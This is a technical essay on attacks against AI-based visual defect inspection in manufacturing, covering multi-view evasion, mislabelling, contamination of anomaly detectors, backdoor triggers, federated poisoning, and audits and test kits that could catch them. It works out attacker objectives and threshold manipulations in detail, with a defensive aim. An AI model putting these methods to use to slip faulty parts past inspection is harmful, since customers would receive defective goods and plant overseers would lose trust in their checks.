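Photographing a part from several angles means an attack has to work in several images at once. The Bosch station described earlier photographs each needle at 18 stops. If a physical attack worked in 82% of views, as the turtle did, and the views were independent, it would succeed at all 18 stops only about 3% of the time. If a scratch were visible at just three stops, the attack would succeed at all three about 55% of the time.

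Real views aren't independent, and an insider may know exactly where the stops are. EOT's average is then the wrong target, because one bad view is enough for rejection. The attacker would instead minimise the worst score:

minimise over δ: max(s₁(δ), s₂(δ), …, s₁₈(δ))

where s_k is the anomaly score at stop k. This is harder than fooling one view but may still be possible. Starting each turn at a random angle would force the attacker to plan for every angle instead of 18 known ones.

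Extra views also cause more false rejects, as happened in the Bosch test, where a detection in any one view was enough to reject a needle.

Imaging at other wavelengths or in 3D can reveal what a surface mark hides. Circuit-board inspection already uses red, green and blue lamps, and *YOLO-pdd* (2024) also lists 3D and X-ray versions. An X-ray could show a hollow solder joint beneath a sticker, and a 3D scanner might detect the sticker's thickness. Paint that matches the metal in white light may look different in infrared. But infrared models can be attacked too. Chattopadhyay and colleagues list five physical attacks on infrared systems that detect people, and Xing and colleagues cite a patch designed for visible and infrared cameras together.

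A cheaper defence is to run two models on the same picture. In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026), a printed stop sign fooled a test vehicle's object detector at 25 and 20 metres, but a segmentation model still recognised it, and the disagreement exposed the attack. The researchers had designed the sign to fool only the object detector, which is an easier test than an attack on both models. Amos suggests comparing the camera's verdict with torque, pressure or barcode readings, and says that fooling two or three sources is "exponentially harder". The article gives no evidence for that, and a torque reading can't reveal a scratch.

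Extra views help against a marked lens only if they come from separate cameras, because turning the part in front of a single camera produces 18 pictures through the same lens.

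## Poisoning: corrupting what the system learns

A poisoning attack takes place during training, so the attacker doesn't have to tamper with every faulty part or its image, as an evasion attack requires. The attacker may have left the company before the first faulty part ships. Plants also retrain their models when a lamp, a material or a product changes, and each retraining is another chance to poison the model.

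### Wrong labels

A classifier or an object detector learns by comparing its predictions with labels that people have assigned to the training images. For a photograph of sheet steel, the label might be a box around a scratch, the word "scratch" and a grade of severity. Someone who can edit these labels can corrupt what the model learns without understanding how it works.

*Poisoning Object Detection Models for Surface Defect Inspection in Steel Manufacturing* is the most direct test of poisoning on factory images. Researchers from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology and the Finnish research centre VTT trained a popular object detector on images from industrial steel production. They aimed to make the detector misjudge a defect's severity, misjudge its size, or miss it entirely, and they tried both changing the labels and altering the images.

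Wrong labels caused significant errors in the model's estimates of defect size and severity, even when less than 12% of the training data was mislabeled. Altered images had little effect on accuracy, even when more than half of the images in a class were poisoned. The main finding is therefore about defects the model detects but misjudges, not defects it misses.

A misjudged defect can still ship if the plant applies size limits to the model's output, as the Bosch needle station does. Suppose that a training set contains many marks 30 pixels wide, and that someone changes the width to 20 pixels in a share q of their labels. A model that minimises squared error learns to answer with the average label for similar marks:

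estimated width = (1 − q) × 30 + q × 20 = 30 − 10q

If a quarter of the labels are wrong, the estimate is 27.5 pixels. Bosch's rules allow marks up to 28 pixels over most of the lower seat, so a needle with this mark would pass. Real detectors use more complicated measures of error, but their size estimates can shift gradually in the same way.

Severity is a choice between categories, so a small share of wrong labels matters less. If 30% of serious scratches are labeled "minor", a well-trained model gives "minor" a probability of about 30% and still classifies the scratch as serious. The classification changes only when more than half of those labels are wrong, but even that many may be a small part of the training data. If serious scratches make up 15% of the training images, changing 60% of their labels affects 9% of the data, which is less than the 12% in the steel study.

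Altered images probably did less damage because they kept their correct labels. A slightly changed picture of a scratch, still labelled as a scratch, teaches the model much the same thing as the original. Engineers often add such variations to training data on purpose.

Images are also mislabelled by accident. *Deep Vision in Smart Manufacturing* (2026) shows mathematically that the error in a model's estimated defect probability has two components, one from the limits of training and one from mislabelled images. Collecting more images reduces the first component, though more slowly at higher image resolution. It doesn't reduce the second if the same share of the new images is mislabelled. The paper suggests that quality managers set an upper limit on the mislabelling rate.

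A limit on the overall rate of labeling errors gives little protection against an attacker who concentrates them in one type of defect. Suppose 50 of the 2,000 images in a training set show a rare type of crack. An attacker who relabels 40 of those 50 as harmless corrupts only 2% of the set but 80% of the examples of that crack.

The usual defence is double labelling, in which two people label each image without seeing each other's answers and a third settles any disagreement. If the first two each mislabel 3% of images and their mistakes are independent, both are wrong on about 0.09%. A dishonest labeller would cause unusually many disagreements, probably about one type of defect.

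A plant can save money by relabeling only a sample of images, but it should sample each type of defect separately. In the example, the plant would need to draw about 145 images from the whole set for a 95% chance of including at least one of the 40 wrong labels. Drawing just three of the 50 crack images would give it a more than 99% chance.

Double labelling fails if both people follow a written standard that someone has quietly loosened. It also can't prevent later changes to the labels, so the plant should keep a signed, dated copy of the originals for comparison.

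A plant can also test every retrained model on a locked reference set of carefully checked images that the people who train the model can't change. The set needs enough examples of each defect. Suppose it has 50 images of a crack that the model normally catches 98% of the time, and the plant investigates whenever a new model misses four or more. An unpoisoned model would trigger an investigation in about 2% of tests. If poisoning had cut the catch rate to 90%, the test would detect the drop about 75% of the time, but it would usually miss smaller drops.

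### Faulty parts among the "good" images

Anomaly detectors that train only on good parts have no defect labels to falsify, but someone still has to decide which images show good parts. If images of faulty parts get in, by accident or on purpose, they can affect both the threshold and the model.

A plant might score 1,000 images of good parts and set its threshold at the 99th percentile, so that ten images score above it. Someone then adds 30 images of faulty parts, all of which score higher than every good part. The top 1% of the 1,030 images is still only about ten, so the threshold moves to about the 11th-highest score, which belongs to a faulty part. About 19 of the 30 faulty images score below the new threshold, and roughly the same share of similar defects would pass inspection.

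In general, if α is the share of images above the threshold, n is the number of good images and m the number of faulty ones, the station catches about

α(n + m) / m

of similar defects once m is large enough to push the threshold into the faulty group. With 30 faulty images, this gives 34%, and with 100 it gives 11%. Up to ten faulty images would do almost no harm, because they would simply take the top ten places. The calculation assumes that contamination changes only the threshold and not the scores.

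The plant's figures would appear to improve, because the station rejected about 1% of good parts before the change and would now reject almost none. An engineer trying to reduce false rejects might welcome the new threshold.

Setting a threshold takes few enough images to check by hand. By Deng's calculation, described earlier, 299 good images are enough to support a 1% limit on false rejects. To protect the threshold, though not the model, two people could inspect the actual parts behind those images, and the plant could lock the set and use it only for setting the threshold.

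Contamination also changes the scores in a memory-bank detector, which measures how far each image patch is from the nearest stored patch. Once the bank contains a scratched patch, a similar scratch has a close match and scores low. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *SoftPatch+* by mixing faulty images from the MVTec AD test set into the good training images.

In one version of the experiment, they removed those faulty images from the test set, so the detector had to find other defects. With 10% contamination, PatchCore reached an AUROC of 98.4%, compared with 98.9% after clean training. In the other version, the faulty images stayed in the test set, and the training set contained copies of them with small rotations, shifts or added noise. PatchCore's AUROC then fell from 99.1% to 77.8%. For hazelnuts it was 40.6%, worse than guessing.

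Contamination therefore makes the system more likely to miss defects that resemble those in the training set, but barely affects its detection of others. This would suit an attacker who wants to ship parts with one particular fault. Testing against a reference set that lacks that fault could fail to reveal the problem. Training on near-copies of the test images is an extreme case, although Wang and colleagues argue that defects on a real production line often look alike.

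The table shows AUROC in per cent for the version with near-copies. In the second row, the software removes whole images that look suspicious. The last two rows show the researchers' own methods, which remove only suspicious patches.

| Filtering | 10% contamination | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8 | 54.3 | 36.8 | 24.2 |
| Whole images | 93.5 | 75.1 | 58.6 | 44.8 |
| SoftPatch | 98.0 | 96.9 | 94.1 | 89.6 |
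| SoftPatch+ | 97.6 | 97.7 | 97.4 | 94.7 |

Without filtering, the AUROC falls far below 50% because the detector's memory bank matches the faulty test images more closely than the good ones. At 40% contamination, nearly every faulty test image probably has a near-copy in the memory bank, but the good test images do not.

SoftPatch compares patches that occupy the same position in different training images and gives each one an outlier score:

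outlier score = average density around the patch's neighbours / density around the patch itself

A patch in a crowded group has an outlier score near 1, and an isolated patch has a higher one. The software discards the 15% of patches with the highest scores and stores the rest in the memory bank with their scores. When a new patch matches a stored one, the detector multiplies the distance between them by the stored patch's outlier score, so a match with a suspicious patch lowers the anomaly score less.

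Most of a faulty image shows undamaged surface, so removing individual patches instead of the whole image preserves useful training data. Checking each patch separately also makes small defects easier to find, because a scratch that hardly changes the whole image can stand out strongly in its own patch.

Similar defects can defeat this kind of filter. If many training images contain the same scratch in the same place, the scratched patches cluster together and no longer look isolated. When Wang and colleagues tried a simpler filter based only on the distance to the nearest neighbour, the AUROC fell from 95.6% at 10% contamination to 70.0% at 40%. SoftPatch+ holds up better at high contamination because it combines the density score with a second score that measures how far a patch lies from the overall average for its position. But the researchers chose their faulty images at random, so the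 experiment doesn't show how well SoftPatch+ would cope with images an attacker chose specifically to get past the filter.

Filtering every training set also has a drawback, because the software discards 15% of the patches even if nothing is wrong with them. In the test with other defects, SoftPatch+ averaged 98.2%, about the same as PatchCore, but on carpet it scored 94.0% against PatchCore's 99.6%.

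The higher contamination levels are unlikely to occur by accident. Wang and colleagues justify them by stating that up to 38.5% of products may be corrupted in some applications, but the survey they cite is about wrong labels, so the figure probably refers to labels, not products. On the example line, where 1% of parts are faulty, an unsorted collection of images would be only 1% contaminated. Accidental contamination does happen, however. The researchers found many small scratches in the supposedly good training images of one product in BTAD, another public dataset of industrial products. SoftPatch improved detection for that product considerably.

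Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, compared how 11 anomaly detectors respond to training-data contamination of 1% to 10%, using sensor readings from a water-treatment testbed instead of photographs. Adding readings recorded during attacks to the normal training data did the most harm, particularly to detectors that rely on distance or local density. Adding random noise to normal readings had little effect, much as altered images did in the steel study. A detector's performance after clean training didn't predict how well it withstood contamination, so the most accurate detector may not be the safest to train on doubtful data.

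Ozbek and colleagues set every threshold with uncontaminated data, so they measured only the damage to the models. A plant that used the same contaminated images to train the model and set the threshold could damage both.

A plant can undo contamination if it records where each image came from. For each image, it should store the part's serial number, the time, the station and the person who approved it, along with a cryptographic checksum. If it then discovers that one shift approved faulty parts, it can remove all of that shift's images. With a memory-bank detector, this only requires deleting entries or rebuilding the bank, without retraining a network. These records prove an image's origin but not the part's quality, so an authorised employee who photographs and approves a faulty part still leaves a valid record.

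Plants that retrain on parts their own station has passed need to be especially careful. On the example line, only about 0.02% of passed parts are faulty in normal operation, which is probably harmless. But if an evasion attack let all 10,000 faulty parts through in a year, they would make up about 1% of passed parts. The next retraining would teach the model that those defects were normal, and it could keep missing them after the attack ended.

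### Backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a model. The model works normally until a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in the image, and then it gives the answer the attacker chose. On an inspection line, the trigger might be a small mark on the part or a spot of light that makes the model pass the part even if it is defective.

In *An Illumination Based Backdoor Attack Against Crack Detection Systems*, Huo, Schmies and colleagues tested a backdoor on images from real laser welding. They welded thin steel sheets in a laboratory and pulled on some until the hot metal cracked. They filmed the process at 778 frames a second and trained a small network to recognise frames with a crack. They chose a spot of light as the trigger because stray light is common in welding and would not look suspicious.

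In an experiment by Huo and colleagues, the attacker can change the training data but doesn't control the training or know which network the plant uses. The researchers added a simulated light spot to one video of a cracking weld and labelled its frames as crack-free. This corrupted about 2% of the training frames, and the model then missed 94% of cracked frames that had the light spot. It still classified about 99% of normal test frames correctly, almost the same as an unpoisoned model.

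They also tried a clean-label attack, which is harder to discover because every poisoned image keeps its correct label, so someone checking the labels finds nothing wrong. The model missed 95% of cracked frames with the trigger, but this required poisoning about 40% of the training frames. Besides adding light to crack-free frames, the researchers had to alter the contrast to make the weld's normal features harder to learn, because the model could otherwise still rely on them.

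The 94% miss rate is for frames, so the share of cracked welds that would pass may differ. In the video that the researchers plotted, the false labels delayed the alarm from frame 1,532 to frame 1,654, which is about 0.16 seconds, or 2.6 millimetres of weld, at the recording and welding speeds they used. A plant that rejects a weld after any alarm would still have rejected this one, but a system that has to stop the welding immediately would have reacted late.

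The test was also small. The published percentages are consistent with a total of 175 cracked frames, about as many as one video contains. The light was digital and always in the same place during training. When the researchers moved it to a corner of the image, the miss rate after the false-label attack fell to between 46% and 67%.

Cheng, Xu and Yuan (2024), in *BadSAD*, built a backdoor for an anomaly detector called DeepSAD. This detector converts each image into a list of numbers, φ(x), and measures how far it lies from c, the centre of the normal images:

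s(x) = ‖φ(x) − c‖²

Training pulls normal images towards the centre and pushes a few known abnormal ones away. To plant the backdoor, Cheng and colleagues put white squares in the corners of some normal images and left their labels correct. This teaches the model that the squares are normal, but usually isn't enough to hide an abnormal image very far from the centre.

They therefore also changed the training objective. One new term keeps abnormal images far enough from the centre that the model rejects them, but close enough that the trigger can move them back inside the threshold. It also keeps triggered normal images near untriggered ones. Another term pulls the triggered images and the abnormal images into tight groups, which makes the trigger easier to learn and stops abnormal images from crossing the threshold without the trigger.

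The table shows the average percentage of abnormal images that passed when they carried the trigger.

| Image set | Clean training | Trigger with correct labels | Trigger with false labels | BadSAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.0 | 4.3 | 84.8 | 97.1 |
| Clothing | 2.3 | 18.5 | 80.1 | 92.9 |
| Small photographs | 26.6 | 54.6 | 71.0 | 86.7 |

BadSAD assumes that a malicious third party controls the entire training process, as a vendor that trains a plant's model might. However, the false-label column shows that an attacker who can only edit the training data and its labels can also do a lot of damage. Keeping training in-house removes the risk of a malicious vendor, but an attacker could still tamper with the data and labels.

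None of these images come from a factory. Each test treated one category, such as shirts, as normal and all the others as abnormal. A shoe looks much less like a shirt than a scratched part looks like a good one, so these success rates can't be carried over to inspection. The detector also performed poorly on the small photographs even after clean training, with an AUROC of 77.4%. The backdoor lowered this to 67.5%, a drop that an ordinary test could reveal. On digits, the AUROC fell by only 1.4 points.

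Cheng and colleagues found that making the threshold strict enough to stop triggered images also spoiled normal detection. Across the range of thresholds where the detector worked best, more than 87% of triggered digit images still passed.

A backdoor can also affect a defect's estimated size. The slides for *Deceiving Defect Detection* describe an attack on a structural monitoring system that estimates a defect's location and size. The trigger reduces the estimated size to below the threshold for intervention. An inspection rule with a size limit has the same weakness, and the record would still list the defect, but as small enough to accept.

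To use a backdoor, the attacker also has to get the trigger into the right images. A supplier could mark its own substandard parts, but an outsider would face the same sorting problem as with an adversarial patch. Using a spot of light as the trigger would avoid that problem, but a regular test with a known faulty part could reveal it, as it could any change to the lighting.

The locked reference set protects poorly against backdoors because its images don't contain the trigger. A poisoned model therefore passes the test, as Huo and colleagues' model did. An audit sample protects better because it doesn't depend on the model.

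Another method looks for the trigger itself by searching for the smallest pattern that makes the model give the same answer for almost any image. If a tiny pattern is enough, the model probably has a backdoor. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) notes that such searches work best for small, fixed patterns and often fail if the trigger is spread over the picture or differs from image to image. They can also be slow and raise false alarms. The welding trigger covered about 14% of the picture and faded towards its edges, so such a search might well have missed it.

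The survey also describes Februus, a defence that finds a suspected trigger in each new image and paints over it before the model classifies the image. This could be dangerous in inspection, because Februus might mistake a real defect for a trigger and paint over it.

Many defences also assume that each image has a single label. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) explains that they therefore don't carry over to object detectors, which can report several defects in one picture. This means a plant that buys a YOLO detector can't rely on a scanner built for classifiers. ODSCAN adapts the search for triggers to object detectors, but it fails when the backdoor isn't designed to turn one particular category into another.

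### Models that several plants train together

Federated learning lets several plants train one model without pooling their images, which may reveal product designs or fault rates. A central server sends the current model to some of the participants. Each trains it further on its own images and returns the updated settings. The server combines them into a new model:

w = p₁w₁ + p₂w₂ + … + pₙwₙ

Here w₁ to wₙ are the participants' updated settings, and the p's are their weights, which add up to 1. The process repeats until the model stops improving. Detection of rare defects improves most, because a fault that occurs twice a year at one plant may occur often enough across 20 plants for the model to learn it. But no participant can inspect another's images or labels, so double labelling and records of data origin work only if every participant applies them honestly.

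Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *PoiCGAN*, simulated an attack on such a system with 20 participants, 40% of them malicious. The server combined ten participants' updates in each of 200 rounds, and from round 50 the malicious participants trained only on poisoned images. A generator network learned to create these images, which looked like one category but carried the label of another, so that the model would mistake the first category for the second.

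The tests used photographs of steel-surface defects, faults on power lines, and textures such as wood and fabric. On average, the shared model gave the attackers' chosen wrong answer for 84.0% of images in the targeted category. The paper's abstract describes this figure as the improvement over earlier attacks, but the results section reports it as the success rate, which was 16 to 31 percentage points higher than the other attacks achieved. Overall accuracy fell from 94.0% to 85.1%.

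These success rates do not measure escapes, because the six steel categories and all the power-line categories are defects, and the texture categories are materials. Labeling a scratch as a patch doesn't get the steel shipped if the plant rejects both. The attack could cause escapes if the plant tolerates patches, or if the attacker used the same method on a model with a "good" category, which Liu and colleagues did not test.

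The share of malicious participants is also high. If the plants belong to one company, an attacker would have to control eight of its sites. In a group of competing companies, one dishonest member seems more plausible, but the attack weakened as the malicious share fell. A single participant can partly compensate by exaggerating its update, but in the experiment this also lowered the model's general accuracy, which made the attack easier to notice.

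The server can screen updates before combining them. Liu and colleagues tested three screening methods, each on a different image set:

- Krum keeps the update that is closest to most of the others. On textures, the attack still succeeded 75.0% of the time.
- RLR adjusts how strongly the model learns from the updates when some of them behave abnormally. On steel defects, the attack succeeded 70.0% of the time.
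- FLAME groups similar updates, limits suspicious ones and adds random noise. On power-line faults, the attack succeeded 56.5% of the time.

The image sets differ, so the results don't show which method works best. The FLAME result also appears to rest on only 23 images, since 13 out of 23 is 56.5%, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 75%. Still, the same defences reduced the earlier attacks to success rates of 9% to 55%, so the new attack is harder to screen out.

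Screening assumes that malicious updates look unusual. Liu and colleagues reduced each update to two numbers and found that their malicious updates were, on average, more than five times closer to the honest ones than those of the earlier attacks. Honest plants also differ in their lamps, cameras and product variants. A strict screen may therefore reject a plant that has useful examples of a rare defect, while a lenient one lets the attacker in.

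A locked reference set is more useful against this attack than against a backdoor, because the attack needs no trigger and the poisoned model misclassifies ordinary, unaltered images of the targeted category. Each plant can test the shared model on its own locked images before installing it, without sending those images to anyone. The plant has to report the results separately for each defect. A nine-point fall in overall accuracy might pass for an ordinary bad training run, but an attack success rate of 84% means the model correctly names at most 16% of the images of the targeted defect.

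## How many faulty goods get out, and which checks catch them

An attack on the model harms customers only through the faulty parts it adds to shipments. The number of escapes depends on three quantities:

escapes = N × f × m

The number of faulty parts that escape each year is N × f × m, where N is the number of parts inspected that year, f is the share that are faulty, and m is the share of faulty parts that inspection misses. On the example line, 1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 200 faulty parts escape a year. An attack changes only m. If it hides half of the faulty parts and the station still misses 2% of the rest, m rises to 51% and escapes rise to 5,100 a year.

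Error rates also differ a good deal between inspection systems without any attacker. *DVQI* (2023) describes a circuit-board inspection system that missed 3.7% of defects and wrongly rejected 1.7% of good components. At that miss rate, the example line would ship 370 faulty parts a year, 170 more than its baseline. An attack that hides one rare type of fault might add about as many, so a plant that doesn't know its normal escape rate would struggle to notice the attack.

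Under a US military specification, *MIL-DTL-0045585E (AR)*, the same product, f × m, should stay below one in a million for critical defects. The example line's figure is 200 in a million. The specification also caps f at 1% and m at 1 in 500 unless the buyer approves more. A line at both caps would have a figure of 20 in a million, so a contractor has to do much better on at least one of them. If f exceeds the agreed maximum, production stops and the contractor reinspects everything from that period. A rise in m is harder to notice, because the plant records missed parts as good.

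### How long an audit takes to find a fault

An audit sample can reveal a rise in m because the recheck doesn't depend on the model. Suppose that a share q of shipped parts is faulty and the plant audits n of them a day. Each audited part is good with probability 1 − q, so the chance that the audit has found at least one faulty part by day t is

1 − (1 − q)^(nt)

This is the standard binomial formula for a sampling plan that allows no faulty parts. Maisano, Ferrara and Franceschini note in *Characteristic Curves for Multiple-Inspector Sampling Plans with Inspection Errors* (2025) that the formula works well when the sample is no more than about a tenth of the lot. The average wait is 1 / (1 − (1 − q)ⁿ) days.

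The example line runs every day, ships about 2,700 parts a day and audits 50 of them. In a broad attack, all 10,000 faulty parts a year pass inspection, so about 1% of shipped parts are faulty (q ≈ 1%). Each day's audit has a 40% chance of finding a faulty part, so the plant takes about 2.5 days on average to find one. By then, it has shipped about 6,900 parts, including 68 more faulty ones than usual.

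A narrow attack lets through only one type of fault, which affects 200 parts a year, and the station handles all other faults normally. The audit has a 1% chance each day of finding the hidden fault, so discovery takes about 99 days. By then, the plant has shipped about 267,000 parts, including 53 faulty ones that got out because of the attack.

The narrow attack releases no more faulty goods before discovery than the broad attack, but it leaves nearly 40 times as many suspect parts. The audit checks about one shipped part in 54, so on average about 54 parts with the hidden fault ship for each one it finds, however rare the fault is. The broad attack's figure is a little higher because the plant ships a full day's parts before it has the audit result. When the fault is rarer, more good parts ship before the audit finds a faulty one, and the plant can't tell which parts are good.

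These are averages, and individual cases vary widely. The narrow attack has a 37% chance of still being undiscovered after 99 days. It takes about 295 days to have a 95% chance of discovering it, compared with six days for the broad attack.

The calculation assumes that faults occur evenly through the year, that the audited parts are chosen at random, and that the plant gets the results the same day. It also assumes that auditors recognise every fault and that finding one is enough to start an investigation. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

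| Assumption | Broad attack: days to discovery | Extra escapes | Parts shipped | Narrow attack: days to discovery | Extra escapes | Parts shipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 parts a day, perfect audit | 2.5 | 68 | 6,900 | 99 | 53 | 267,000 |
| Auditors find 80% of faults | 3.0 | 81 | 8,200 | 124 | 66 | 334,000 |
| Plant reacts only to a second find | 4.5 | 120 | 12,200 | 198 | 106 | 534,000 |
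| 200 parts a day | 1.2 | 31 | 3,100 | 25 | 13 | 68,000 |

Requiring a second find is quite realistic, because a single part with the hidden fault looks like a normal escape. Even without an attack, the example line has 200 normal escapes, and the audit finds one about every 99 days.

Many sampling plans also tolerate a few defects. *Visual Inspection of Medicinal Products for Parenteral Use* (Posset, Krumbein and colleagues, 2025), a guide to inspecting injectable medicines, recommends manually checking a random sample of containers that have passed inspection. It allows no critical defects in the sample, but limited numbers of major and minor ones. If the example plant judged each day's 50 parts as a separate sample and tolerated one faulty part in each, it would take about 11 days on average to discover the broad attack and more than 50 years to discover the narrow one. Keeping a running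 count of each type of fault across days avoids this.

When a sample fails, Posset and colleagues recommend inspecting the whole batch again and then taking a second sample under tighter limits. They warn that an automated system that missed a defect once will probably miss it again. A tampered model is almost certain to repeat the miss, so the second inspection has to use a different method.

### Watching the reject rate

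An attack that hides faults also reduces the number of rejected parts. The example line normally rejects 14,750 parts a year, or about 40 a day. In the broad attack, only the false rejects remain, about 14 a day. Random variation typically moves the daily count by about six, so the drop would be noticeable on the first day, probably before the audit found anything.

The narrow attack removes about one reject every two days. In the total count, this shortfall would take about three and a half years to exceed three standard deviations, a common limit for an alarm. A separate count for each type of fault would show it much sooner. The station normally rejects about 196 parts a year with the targeted fault, and the chance of seeing none for nine days is less than 1%. A plant watching 50 types of fault would need a stricter limit to avoid constant false alarms, but could still react in under three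 weeks, compared with 99 days for the audit.

This requires a model that identifies the type of defect, which a plain anomaly detector doesn't do. Real faults also come in clusters, so two weeks with few or no faults may only mean that someone has repaired the machine that caused them.

Posset and colleagues recommend limits for individual defects as well as for whole classes of defect. Their examples, such as 1% to 3% for major defects, are upper limits, meant to reveal a production problem. A plant worried about tampering also needs a lower limit, because otherwise it may mistake a sudden fall in rejects for better quality.

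An attacker who controls the model could keep the number of rejects steady by rejecting good parts in place of faulty ones. The broad attack would require about 27 such rejections a day, and the narrow one about one every two days. Examining a sample of rejected parts would expose the broad attack, because nearly all of them would be good, compared with the usual third.

However, the plant shouldn't ship rejected parts just because a person thinks they look fine. *Automated Visual Inspection*, an article on pharmaceutical manufacturing, reports that some companies have staff recheck what the machine rejects, and says this can release defective items. If people rechecked the 9,800 faulty parts that the example station rejects each year and missed the faults in 15% of them, they would release 1,470 faulty parts, more than seven times as many as the line normally lets through.

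### Test parts that are known to be faulty

Many plants regularly send parts with known defects through the inspection station to check that it rejects them. For sterile medicines, European rules require this before start-up and at regular intervals throughout a batch, according to text quoted in PDA Letter, a pharmaceutical trade magazine. Posset and colleagues recommend running a test kit before and after each batch, but allow a shortened kit of "more apparent defects", such as large particles and cracked or empty containers.

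If an attack affects every part and the kit includes the kind of fault it hides, the test reveals the attack immediately. This could cut the detection time for the narrow attack from 99 days to one. But a test using only obvious defects would miss an attack that hides fine scratches.

These tests mainly find hardware problems. *Q&As on Automated Visual Inspection (AVI)*, guidance for drug manufacturers, lists failed cameras, lamps and cables, as well as selection of the wrong inspection program. It treats the image-processing settings as stable between formal qualifications, provided the plant controls all changes. This assumption is reasonable for wear and accidents, but an attacker makes changes that the plant doesn't control.

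According to the same guidance, a machine that passes the test before and after a batch was probably working throughout. This inference works for a fault like a broken lamp, which lasts until someone replaces the lamp. But an intruder can raise the threshold after the opening test and restore it before the closing one, so the plant also needs a change log that the intruder can't edit.

A backdoor can pass such tests even if the attacker never touches the system again, for the same reason that it passes a locked reference set: the test parts don't carry the trigger. *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), which deals with industrial fault detection, writes the attacker's training goal as

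minimise over θ: L_clean + λ · L_trigger

The first term is the model's error on ordinary data. The second is its failure to give the attacker's answer when the trigger is present, and λ sets the balance between them. Training keeps the first term low, so running the same kit more often doesn't help detect the attack.

Like the poisoned welding model described earlier, backdoored models in other recent experiments mostly looked normal without the trigger. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), accuracy on normal pictures fell by at most 3.3 percentage points. A mushroom detector in *Dynamic Mask-Based Backdoor Attack Against Vision AI Models* (2026) labelled a deadly species as edible when the trigger was present, but its recall on normal pictures was 95%, compared with 91.6% for the unpoisoned detector. In *When the World Lies* (2026), three of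 four poisoned models fell within the normal range on every check a buyer would be likely to run, while the fourth stood out clearly.

None of these experiments used physical test parts, but the reason for the result applies to such parts too. *SAGE* (2026) describes an even harder case, in which poisoning changes the model's answer for a single chosen input. A test kit would reveal this only if it happened to contain that input.

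A plant can improve its chances by making up the kit from real faulty parts found in recent audits, including some from every supplier. If a supplier has been marking its bad parts with a trigger, some of the test parts will carry the mark. Parts with artificial defects won't. According to *Q&As on Automated Visual Inspection (AVI)*, a neural network may also learn to recognise how someone made an artificial defect instead of the defect itself. The station could then reject every part in the kit and still miss the same fault in production.

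The number of test parts matters too. The US military specification requires a contractor to test 0.7/m defective parts, where m is the permitted error rate, and the equipment must reject them all. For a permitted rate of 1 in 500, that is 350 parts. A machine that misses 1 in 500 defective parts would pass this test about half the time. To be 95% sure of catching such a machine, the contractor would need about 1,500 defective parts, far more than anyone would run before each batch.

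### How well people inspect

Human inspectors can catch some of the defects that a fooled camera passes, but they miss many. In *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts*, 82 inspectors examined 140 parts of the kind used in nuclear weapons. They rejected 85% of the defective parts, slightly above an industry average of 80%, but also 35% of the good ones. *Improving Manufacturing Applications of Machine Learning by Understanding Defect Classification* reports that inspectors catch 50% to 80% of defective machined products, and that reaching the upper end takes considerable training.

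False alarms at the rate See reports would undermine the audit more than missed defects would. Inspectors auditing 50 parts a day would wrongly reject about 17 of them. The narrow attack's hidden fault would turn up about once every 117 days, and in that time inspectors would reject about 2,000 good parts. See describes the false-reject rate as unusually high, so most plants should do better, but a plant still needs a more precise measurement to confirm what its auditors find.

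Automation can make people worse at inspection. See, Drury and colleagues explain in *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century* that an inspector who used to search for defects becomes a passive supervisor of a machine and finds it harder to stay alert. They add that human detection becomes ineffective when only about one part in a million is defective. The hidden fault in the narrow attack is more common than that, but someone rechecking every passed part would still see it only once in about 5,000 parts. Rožanec and colleagues cite research showing that people tend to shift responsibility for decisions onto machines. Reviewers should therefore judge a part before they see the model's result.

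A small, careful audit is a better use of people than constant supervision. Posset and colleagues recommend inspecting each container for about ten seconds, half against a white background and half against a black one. They suggest a break of at least five minutes after every half hour, and no more than four hours of inspection a day. At ten seconds each, 50 parts take about eight minutes and 200 take 33. Rechecking all 2,700 would take seven and a half hours, so it would need two people.

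Several inspectors can also examine the same parts without knowing each other's verdicts. Maisano and colleagues calculate that a majority vote works well even with moderate to high error rates, while requiring unanimous approval rejects too many good lots. At See's rates, a majority vote of three inspectors would catch 94% of faulty parts, compared with 85% for a single inspector, and wrongly reject 28% of good ones, compared with 35%. These figures assume that the inspectors make mistakes independently, but all three may well miss the same faint scratch.

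### Functional tests and a second sensor

Electrical and functional tests check whether a product works, whatever it looks like. A test that sends a current through a circuit board can find a broken connection even if visual inspection missed it. It can't find a scratch, and it may miss a cracked solder joint that still conducts during the test but fails a year later.

Suppose that the example line makes circuit boards and that a functional test after the camera catches 90% of the faulty ones. About one board fails this test every two days in normal operation, compared with about 25 a day in the broad attack. The test would cut escapes from 10,000 a year to 1,000, and the sudden increase in failures would reveal the attack within a day. The test would offer no protection against a careful attacker, who would choose a fault that doesn't affect the test result.

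A second sensor works in a similar way. The US military specification lets contractors use two or more inspection machines instead of one with a very low error rate. If the example line added a sensor that also misses 2% of faulty parts, and the two sensors' errors were independent, escapes without an attack would fall from 200 a year to four. If an attacker then blinded the camera completely, the second sensor would still limit escapes to 200 a year. Adding it would also about double the number of false rejects.

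The benefit of using several sensors depends on how different they are. *Evaluation of different defect-inspection setups for injection molding parts* found that the number of defects detected rose almost in proportion to the number of video frames inspected. More frames help against accidental misses, but someone who controls the image link can alter them all. Two cameras that run the same model file also share a weakness, even if they use separate computers. An X-ray or laser height sensor shares much less of the camera's weakness, but it also sees different defects. If that second sensor can detect only 60% of the line's faults, at least 4,000 faulty parts a year would still get out when the camera is blinded.

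### Signed images and model files

A digital signature can protect the image on its way to the model. The camera uses a secret key to calculate a code from the image, and the inspection computer checks that the code matches. If someone changes even one pixel by one brightness level after the code is calculated, the check fails. This would stop the digital evasion attacks described earlier if the attacker altered images between the camera and the computer, and the model would not need to be more robust.

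The signature can't protect against anything that happens before the camera calculates it. The camera will still properly sign a picture affected by a sticker on the part, a changed lamp or a scratched lens. An attacker who has taken over the camera's software can also produce properly signed pictures.

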